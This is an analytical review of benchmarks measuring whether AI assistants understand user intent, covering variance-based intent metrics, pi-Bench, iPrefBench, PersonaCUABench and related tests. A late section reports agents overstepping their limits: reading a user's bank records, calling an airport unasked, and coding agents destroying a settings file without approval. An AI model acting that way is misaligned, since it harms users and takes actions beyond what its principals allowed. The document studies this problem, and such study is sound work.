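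Yin and colleagues describe the gains in unseen domains as strong generalization. The 24-point gain in the general domain is large, but one of that domain's two datasets also counts as daily life, so the model had probably trained on similar material. The gains on the hard set are weaker evidence than they look. That set consists of questions the untrained model got wrong, so almost any change to its answers, even to random guessing, would raise its score.

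Training also helps separate labeling conventions from random mistakes in the answer key, since a model can learn a convention from examples but not a random mistake. On the 50 hard e-commerce questions, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 4.5% to 65.5% after training, so most of those labels follow some learnable rule. On news and policy questions, its score stayed below 15% even after training. Those labels may be unreliable, or the questions may be difficult.

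The scores below chance come mostly from selecting questions that models fail, and unfamiliar labeling rules probably explain much of that failure. The full-set scores of 50 to 60% are more meaningful, but they also depend on both understanding and knowledge of the labels. Human annotators normally work from guidelines, whereas the models were given neither guidelines nor examples. Giving the models a page of guidelines for each dataset would be an easy way to find out how much of the shortfall comes from not knowing the labeling rules.

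### Changing the words and keeping the request

Zhang, Singh and colleagues, in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, had already argued that the usual scores for intent classification don't reveal gaps in semantic understanding. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, use no labels. They reason that a model that understands a request should give the same answers however someone words it, and different answers when someone wants something else. A traveler who asks "Is there any way to get to Terminal B faster?" should get the same advice as one who asks "Terminal B is so far—any shortcuts?"

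Models answer partly at random, so one has to compare many answers. Kunievsky and Evans use questions with numerical answers and split the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, into three parts. Here is an invented case in which a model estimates how many kilocalories an hour of exercise burns, answering each wording twice:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 200, 300 | 300, 400 | 300 |
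| Running | 500, 600 | 600, 700 | 600 |

The overall mean is 450, and the total variance is 27,500. It breaks down like this:

- The mean for each activity is 150 away from the overall mean, which contributes 150² = 22,500.
- The mean for each wording is 50 away from the mean for its activity, which contributes 50² = 2,500.
- Each answer is 50 away from the mean for its wording, which contributes another 2,500.

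Dividing by the total gives three shares that add up to 1. Intent sensitivity (IS) is 0.82, articulation sensitivity (AS) is 0.09, and the rest, which Kunievsky and Evans call model uncertainty (MU), is also 0.09. In general terms, with *v* for the answer, *I* for the intent and *p* for the wording:

- IS = Var(E[*v* | *I*]) / Var(*v*)
- AS = E[Var(E[*v* | *p*] | *I*)] / Var(*v*)
- MU = E[Var(*v* | *p*)] / Var(*v*)

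Two summary figures follow from these. The meaningful variability share, MVS = IS / (IS + AS), leaves out the randomness and asks how much of the remaining variation comes from intent. The intent comprehension index (ICI) is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS:

ICI = 2 × MVS × IS / (MVS + IS)

Two more invented models show why one needs both figures:

| | IS | AS | MU | MVS | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
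| Model X | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Model Y | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

Model Y has the higher MVS because wording hardly affects it. Hardly anything else does either, including what the user asks, and three quarters of its variation is noise. The index correctly ranks Model X above Model Y.

The index is less balanced than it looks, however. Substituting the definition of MVS simplifies it to

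ICI = 2 × IS / (1 + IS + AS)

When IS is 0.50, the index is 0.67 if wording has no effect and 0.50 if wording accounts for all the remaining variation. A model whose answers depend heavily on how people phrase a question therefore scores only 0.17 lower, so AS is a better measure of this problem than the index.

### Estimates from five models

Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write estimation questions about transportation, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question has a blank that can be filled in 12 ways. In a question about energy use, for example, the blank could be "walking", "running" or "typing". To reword a question, GPT-4.1 translated it through two other languages and back into English. GPT-4.1 then discarded versions whose meaning had changed, and a program picked the ten most different ones. Five models answered each version 25 times.

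The paper reports an average of 354,499 answers per model. The main text lists 24 questions, which would give only 24 × 12 × 10 × 25 = 72,000 answers, but the appendix lists 24 questions on *each* of the five topics, which brings the planned total to 360,000. The average is lower because the models failed to give a usable number in a small fraction of cases.

Differences in what the question asked about accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two small Llama models (3 and 8 billion parameters) and about 50% in the three larger models (Llama 70B and the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3). The small models had the higher MVS, like Model Y, and the larger ones had the higher index. Llama 70B scored only slightly higher on the index than Gemma 12B, so size alone doesn't explain the differences.

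Three of the paper's examples show what the shares look like in practice:

| Question | Model | IS | AS | MU | ICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles crossing a bridge per hour, at various times | Llama 3B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Average daily waiting time, in various situations | Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Monthly hours that a city's social planning department spends on various tasks | Gemma 27B | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

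In the last case, the model estimated the time spent on event coordination at around 40 hours for some wordings and above 100 for others. A planner who relied on one of those estimates would not know how much it depended on the wording.

The general pattern seems solid, since using only 5 answers per wording instead of 25 hardly changes the shares. The exact shares are less certain. AS averages 16% across the five models in one of the paper's robustness checks and 27% in another, although both use the same kind of statistical model. MU also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lowering the temperature reduces MU, especially in the small models, and raises IS and AS together because the shares must add up to 1. A developer could therefore raise a model's measured intent sensitivity by lowering the temperature, without improving the model's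 understanding.

### What counts as a different intent

In most of these questions, the "intent" is only a changed input. Someone who asks about running instead of walking still wants a calorie estimate, and names the activity. A model can pass by reading the word "running", without working out anything the user left unsaid, so the index can't show whether a model notices an indirect request or a hidden intent.

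Different inputs sometimes have similar correct answers. The bicycle question includes weekdays and schooldays, which should have nearly the same answer. Another question asks for the average body mass index of various groups, including adults and middle-aged adults. A well-informed model would give similar answers for these two groups, which would lower its intent sensitivity.

A model can also be consistently wrong. A program that answered the calorie question by multiplying the number of letters in the activity's name by 100 would output 700 for running, 700 for reading and 400 for yoga, however anyone worded the question. All the variation in its answers would come from the activity, so IS, MVS and the index would all be a perfect 1.

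Kunievsky and Evans accept this consequence. In their example, a model trained on data from 2020 gives consistent but outdated answers about the economy in 2023, which suggests that it understood the question but lacked the facts. That inference is reasonable, and they present the index as a supplement to accuracy. They also show how to apply the same split to whether answers are correct, which shows whether errors depend on the topic or on the phrasing. But the letter-counting program gets a high index and understands nothing, so a high index without a check on accuracy isn't evidence of understanding.

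In pragmatics, the most doubtful assumption is that wording shouldn't matter. Speakers often choose an unusual wording to imply something, as Grice's reviewer did when he avoided the word "sang." The plain-language summary of *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* treats a simple question about the quickest route to Terminal B as the same request as "My flight is boarding soon, is there a shortcut to Terminal B?" The second traveler might also want to know whether airport staff can help, and an assistant that gave both travelers the same directions would be less useful, even though its articulation sensitivity would be zero.

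Translating questions back and forth probably removes many such hints, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out much of what pragmatic competence is for. Some of the reworded questions will still have changed in meaning. Two people who checked 200 of them agreed that the meaning was the same in 175 and had changed in 3, and disagreed about the other 22. Picking the ten most different versions may also favor those whose meaning has changed.

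The measure works best where wording clearly ought to be irrelevant. In a smaller experiment, the same five models decided whether a bank should approve a loan, given one of 12 applicant profiles and one of ten wordings of the bank's instructions. "Approve" and "reject" have no variance, so Kunievsky and Evans used entropy (H), which measures how unpredictable the decision is:

H(decision) = I(decision; applicant) + I(decision; wording | applicant) + H(decision | applicant, wording)

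Each I measures how much knowing the applicant or the wording reduces the unpredictability of the decision. The two Gemma models' decisions depended mostly on the applicant. Llama 70B's also depended noticeably on how the instructions were worded, which is not a defensible reason to reject someone. For similar reasons, Kunievsky and Evans suggest using AS to check whether an assistant treats people differently because of their dialect or education.

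The same calculation could test pragmatic competence more directly if the words stayed fixed and the situation changed, as in the Korean stories where "It's nice outside" is sometimes a weather report and sometimes a suggestion to go out. IS would then measure how much a model's replies depend on what the speaker meant in each situation, and a model that used only the sentence would score zero.

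## Testing a personal assistant on what the user left unsaid

Even in that test, the prompt would contain everything the model needed. When people hand a job to a personal assistant, they may leave out details that it can find only in earlier conversations and files, or by asking. For example, the user who asked for a flight to Chicago didn't mention that they hate leaving before eight. Such gaps seem common. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant and judged that more than half lacked critical information.

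*π-BENCH* (2026), from a group of Chinese universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, introduced a test that counts how many of the unstated requirements the user eventually has to supply.

### Counting what the user has to supply

π-Bench has 100 tasks and five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user brings 20 tasks, one after another, to an agent that keeps its files between sessions. The tasks contain 524 hidden intents. In one, the researcher asks for several papers on their research theme from a list of accepted papers. They don't say what the theme is, how many papers they want, or that they would like to know which ones are worth following up. Earlier sessions may have settled some of this.

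GPT-5.4 plays the user. After each reply from the agent, it goes through the hidden intents that are still open:

1. If the reply or a file the agent has produced already meets an intent, the intent counts as completed.
2. If the agent has asked a question specifically about an intent, the user answers, and the intent counts as elicited. (The paper's own term for this is "inferred.") "Anything else?" is not specific enough.
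3. If the agent has asked no such question, the user volunteers one missing requirement, which counts as provided.

The session ends when no intent is open and the agent has given its final answer. There are two scores:

proactivity = (completed + elicited) / all hidden intents

completeness = checklist items met / all checklist items

The checklists contain 678 concrete requirements, for example, that a certain file exists or that an order contains the right product. Programs check 168 of them and GPT-5.4 judges the other 510.

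Suppose the user leaves five requirements for the trip to Chicago unstated. The agent completes two intents by looking at earlier bookings and picking a flight after eight and an aisle seat. It elicits a third by asking how much the hotel may cost. The user has to provide the other two, that the hotel should be near the client's office and that a colleague needs the itinerary. Proactivity is therefore (2 + 1) / 5 = 60%.

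A second agent books the first flight it finds and waits for the user to object. The user states all five requirements, one message at a time, and the agent carries out each one correctly. Its completeness can be 100% even though its proactivity is 0%. A score based only on finished tasks would therefore not reflect the work the user did.

It would also overstate the second agent's performance, because the simulated user never gives up and never forgets a requirement. A real traveler might accept the six o'clock flight after the third correction, or forget the itinerary until the colleague calls to ask for it.

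### How far the two scores come apart

The nine models in the study were current in spring 2026. These are five of them, with all figures in percent:

| | Proactivity | Completeness | Intents completed | Elicited | Provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 56.8 | 12.3 | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 11.2 | 28.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 10.5 | 26.4 |
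| Seed2.0 Pro | 58.4 | 52.1 | 50.2 | 11.3 | 38.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1 | 61.6 | 44.3 | 9.9 | 45.9 |

Kimi K2.5 scored 4 points below GPT-5.4 on completeness but 24 points below it on proactivity. Its users got nearly the same results but had to explain much more. Seed2.0 Pro found out more of what users wanted than Kimi did, but made more mistakes in the work.

All nine models asked few questions, each eliciting between 8% and 12% of hidden intents, so the differences in proactivity come almost entirely from how often a model met a requirement without being told about it.

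The ranking at the top depends on how the results are averaged, so someone choosing between GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 Plus and Claude Opus 4.6 can ignore their order. GPT-5.4 comes first on the proactivity score, which gives each task equal weight. If each hidden intent gets equal weight instead, Qwen comes first, with the completed and elicited columns adding up to 74%, compared with 72% for Claude and 69% for GPT-5.4. The main reason is probably that the pharmacist's tasks contain 195 of the 524 intents, and both Qwen and Claude did better than GPT-5.4 on those tasks.

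The gap between completeness and proactivity was especially wide in a small category of five tasks, in which the law trainee passes on legal work or sets up reminders for it. Completeness averaged 84.1% and proactivity 38.1%. The agents could usually write the message or document, but they left it to the user to bring up missing papers, obstacles and next steps. That limits their usefulness, since a handover is meant to let the next person start work.

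Earlier sessions helped mainly with proactivity. For three models, the researchers ran the last task in each group of related tasks without the earlier sessions. Proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average, but completeness fell by only 2.5, because the simulated user supplied whatever the agent could no longer look up. A buyer who looked only at completeness would therefore underestimate how much an assistant's memory matters.

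### How much to trust these numbers

All nine models ran in the same agent framework, adapted from the open-source Nanobot. This makes the comparison fair, but a finished product may store and search old conversations quite differently. Since access to earlier sessions raises the proactivity score by nearly ten points, a product's memory system could matter as much as its model.

GPT-5.4 played the user, acted as the grader and was also one of the nine models tested. Three experts checked its grading in 120 sessions, spread evenly over the models. They disagreed with 1.5% of its decisions about hidden intents and 2.7% of those about checklist items. This shows that the grading is accurate overall, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-5.4 slightly favored itself. If all the errors on hidden intents involved one model, the error rate for that model could be 13%, and GPT-5.4 leads in proactivity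 by 1.5 points. Strong favoritism is unlikely, though, because GPT-5.4 did not score highest on completeness, where it graded most of the items.

The more serious weakness is that the proactivity formula doesn't penalize unnecessary questions. An agent that began every task with forty specific questions would probably score close to 100%, even if it asked about things the user had told it the day before.

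### More access to the user's life

*Claw-Anything* (2026) tests agents that can see far more of what a user does. Each of its 200 tasks comes with months of simulated activity in email, calendars, notes and other services. This activity averages about 190,000 words per task, most of them irrelevant. Some tasks contain a hidden conflict. For example, the calendar may show no problem, while a chat message from the same morning contradicts it.

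GPT-5.5 had the best result, passing 34.5% of tasks in a single attempt and 20% in all three attempts. These scores are not comparable with GPT-5.4's 66% completeness on π-Bench, because a pass here requires the right final outcome, while completeness gives credit for each item on a checklist. A π-Bench task has about seven items. If an agent met each one independently with a probability of 66%, it would meet all seven only about 5% of the time. An agent that meets one item is probably more likely to meet the others on the same task, so the true figure would be higher, but a demanding pass mark can still make a similar performance look far worse.

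Some tasks contain no request. The agent looks through the user's digital world from time to time and has to notice something worth recommending. Agents passed 6.7% of these tasks, compared with 25.9% of those that began with a request. Noticing what to recommend is harder than finding the hidden intents in a request, because with a request the agent at least knows which job the user has in mind.

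Low scores on *Claw-Anything* don't necessarily mean that models misunderstand people. The most common failure was that an agent found the relevant information and then didn't act on it successfully. Asking too many questions or getting stuck in loops was also a more frequent cause of failure for Claude Opus 4.7 than for the other models examined. The benchmark doesn't score unstated needs separately, so it is better evidence of whether an agent can handle a cluttered digital environment than of whether it knows what its user wants.

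### Do assistants ask, and about the right things?

In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), simulated travelers answer the agent's questions indirectly. For example, one who wants a direct flight says that they keep a packed schedule and like to minimize time in transit. The agent therefore has to ask a good question and then work out what the answer implies, which makes this one of the few tests that combine the two abilities. On average, the models' answers matched everything the traveler wanted only 20% of the time.

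These models are from 2025. GPT-4o scored 0.33 out of 1 when it could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, and 0.71 when it could recommend several and was scored on the best one. An assistant that doesn't know what its user wants can score well by offering a long list, but the user then has to choose from it.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models ask clarifying questions. They took 250 complete requests from real users and wrote two vaguer versions of each. For "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications," one version left out the verb and the other was "Help me work on this article." On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, and none of the other six models asked more often.

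They then tried to make one model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more. The table gives the percentage of requests to which it responded with a question:

| | Goal removed | Goal and details removed | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| After training on which questions pay off | 88.4 | 91.2 | 5.2 |

The prompt made the model ask clarifying questions more often for every kind of request. It asked about complete requests slightly more often than about those with no clear goal, so it had not become better at detecting missing information. The training compared several possible questions at each point in a conversation and favored those that drew out more of the missing information, immediately or later. This taught the model to distinguish complete requests from incomplete ones, at least on requests like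 those in the benchmark. But on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with more than one possible answer, the trained model asked for clarification on only 16% of the ambiguous questions.

The low rates in the first row are not as bad as they look, because the answer key marks every vague request as calling for a question. Someone who asks an assistant to "work on this article, five bullet points" probably wants a summary, and a good assistant would write one without asking. Removing the goal only lowered the untrained Qwen model's score for covering what the user wanted from 0.58 to 0.49. Removing the details as well lowered it to 0.38, so the case for asking is much stronger when both are missing.

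### Separating what to look up from what to ask

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by specifying where the agent should get each missing detail. The team, from Apple and Ohio State University, built 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone whose owner has a history of 3,051 recorded activities. When the owner says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow," the agent can find the restaurant in the history, so asking about it would be a nuisance. The agent does have to ask about the time and the number of guests, because they depend on the occasion.

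Borrowing from Grice's maxim of quantity, Ning and colleagues score the agent's questions in two ways:

recall = details the agent asked about / details only the user could supply

precision = details the agent asked about / all its requests for information

Here "details the agent asked about" covers only those that the history doesn't contain, and each counts once. An agent that guesses loses recall, and one that asks about the restaurant, or asks the same thing twice, loses precision. These are some of the results, in percent:

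| | Tasks fully right | Required actions done | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to clarify first | 53.8 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 42.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 10.6 | 70.6 |

Claude Opus 5 carried out 92% of the required actions but got fewer than half of the tasks right for this particular user. It would book a table, but often at the wrong time or for the wrong number of people. Sometimes the agents missed that there was a choice to make. When a request for a round trip gave no dates, one agent left the dates that the app had filled in. In other cases, Qwen3.8-27B considered in its written reasoning whether to ask the user, but then guessed.

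A model can also get details right by guessing. Kimi K3 asked about only 16% of the details it couldn't have known, yet got 39% of them right. (The two figures use slightly different averages, but that can't explain so large a gap.) Ning and colleagues had tried to prevent lucky guesses by choosing values that differed from the app's defaults where possible. A score based only on correct outcomes would still give Kimi credit for them.

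In the third row of the table, Claude Sonnet 5 had to look for gaps in the request and ask about them before starting. It then did better than Opus 5 did without that step. Precision fell, but the tradeoff is easier to judge from rough counts over all 130 tasks than from percentages. The agent found out nearly 100 necessary details instead of 30, and made about 130 unnecessary requests instead of 20. It completed 19 more tasks correctly and made about 180 more requests, counting both necessary and unnecessary ones.

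So the extra questions are worth asking if a botched task causes the user more trouble than answering nine or ten questions. That is probably true of a table booked for the wrong evening but probably not of a playlist with the wrong songs.

Agents still need to ask questions when they have more information about the user. As the agents saw more of the history, they got more of the inferable details right and asked fewer unnecessary questions, but they also asked about fewer of the details missing from the history. Qwen3.8-27B's recall fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with all of it. Perhaps agents with a long record of someone's habits can more easily find a precedent for almost any guess, so they guess instead of asking.

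As in π-Bench, one model (Claude Sonnet 5) played the user, judged the results and was also one of the models tested. On 100 sampled runs, its verdicts on whether a task had succeeded agreed with people's in 97% of cases, and using another model as the judge gave consistent results.

### The same task from different people

The most recent models are in *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tests nine, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers took 74 browser tasks from existing benchmarks and gave each model the original instruction for each task, plus four versions in the words of simulated people: an expert, an older adult, a young adult and someone working to a deadline.

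The models met 69% of the requirements on average with the original instructions, but only 44% with the personal versions. GPT-6 Astra fell from 68% to 43% and Claude Opus 5.5 from 68% to 47%. The agents could ask up to five questions per task, but only 24% of the 609 questions they asked were about a requirement that the user had left out. Neither making GPT-6 Astra ask a question nor showing it the user's profile recovered the loss.

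Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which still used the original instruction. In one hiring task, an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent anything to a freelancer. The agent, running on MiniMax M3, stopped before sending the offer. The user rated it 5 out of 5, but the checker recorded a failure. Of the runs that lost points, 11% were ones where the agent stopped as the user had asked.

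Even when an agent met every requirement of the original task, the simulated people gave it the top rating only 63% of the time, compared with 84% when the request was the original instruction. The raters are language models too, so these figures are only a rough guide to how satisfied real people would be.

### Doing more than the user asked

An agent that ignored the older user's condition and sent the offer could have passed. Tests of hidden needs mostly check whether an agent does too little, but an agent can also read too much into a request.

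In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the day's goals required. For example, the agent called the airport without being asked and read the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Both actions could pass for initiative. If the budget had been a hidden intent in π-Bench, reading the bank records to work it out could have raised the agent's proactivity score. The π-Bench researchers warn that an agent that infers too much may act beyond the user's intent or misuse private information, but neither of their scores measures this directly.

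With coding agents, the damage can be harder to undo. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes harmless tasks in which an agent does what the user asked but also takes steps the user never approved. In its opening example, three of four agents destroyed an old settings file. The paper explains that this behavior is hard to test because users rarely list what is off limits, and if the test's prompt does so, the agent only has to follow the list instead of working out the limits. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission for something nobody intended.

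The developers' published rules address both errors. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training its models, says Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that misunderstands "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

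This advice is sensible and close to the earlier rule of thumb for when to ask. Moving the files into folders is easy to reverse, so an assistant could do that without asking but check before deleting anything. However, the rules include no limit on how often a model may get this wrong, and the developers' intentions aren't evidence of how their models behave.

### Does any benchmark penalize both errors?

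Several benchmarks penalize both guessing and unnecessary questions. Ning and colleagues use recall and precision, and Zhang and colleagues include complete requests that need no question. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), HiL-Bench penalizes both asking too much and failing to consult a person when necessary. Build What I Mean, the game with colored blocks, combines both penalties in one score by deducting points for questions and for mistakes.

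Recall and precision don't capture unrequested actions. An agent could ask exactly the right questions about the restaurant, book the right table, then send invitations to everyone who came last time, and still score perfectly on both. Tests that inspect the final state of a database, such as τ-bench, can detect some of these actions, but they don't measure how much the agent found out without the user's help. None of the benchmarks described here gives separate scores for missed needs, unnecessary questions and unrequested actions on the same tasks. Researchers could build one fairly easily by adding a list of things that should stay unchanged to each π-Bench or iPrefBench task.

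### Which scores to ask for

For now, someone choosing an assistant has to put the picture together from several numbers:

| Score | What it tells the buyer |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks completed correctly | Whether the assistant can do the work once it knows what the user wants |
| Proactivity | How many unstated requirements it handles before the user has to spell them out |
| Recall of details only the user knows | How often it asks instead of guessing |
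| Precision of its questions | How much of the user's time it wastes |
| Rate of unrequested actions | Whether it is safe to leave alone with files, money and messages |

How much each one matters depends on the job. For drafting text, the second is probably the most important, because a wrong guess does little harm and the user will read the draft anyway. For an assistant that can spend money or delete files, the last should take priority, and low precision is acceptable in exchange for high recall. A score on an intent-labeling test such as IntentGrasp is a poor substitute for any of these.

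An assistant's score can also depend on the instructions and memory it had during the test. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 15 points on iPrefBench just from having to clarify first, more than the 8.5 points separating it from Opus 5. If the product being sold doesn't include that step, the higher score doesn't apply to it.

These papers don't cover the leading models of December 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4), so a buyer may have to run a small trial. Thirty real requests from the past few months would be enough, in their original wording and with copies of the files they refer to. Before the trial, the people who made the requests should write down what they wanted, including what they didn't say. Afterwards, they can count the details they had to add, the unnecessary questions the assistant asked and the things it did that they hadn't wanted.

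Converting the counts into time makes them easier to compare. Suppose that over 30 requests, assistant A leaves 60 requirements for the user to add and asks 10 unnecessary questions, while B leaves 20 and asks 70. If it takes a minute to notice and correct an omission and ten seconds to answer a question, the user spends about 62 minutes on these with A and about 32 with B. B is the better choice even though it asks seven times as many unnecessary questions, unless it also did something that took more than half an hour to fix.
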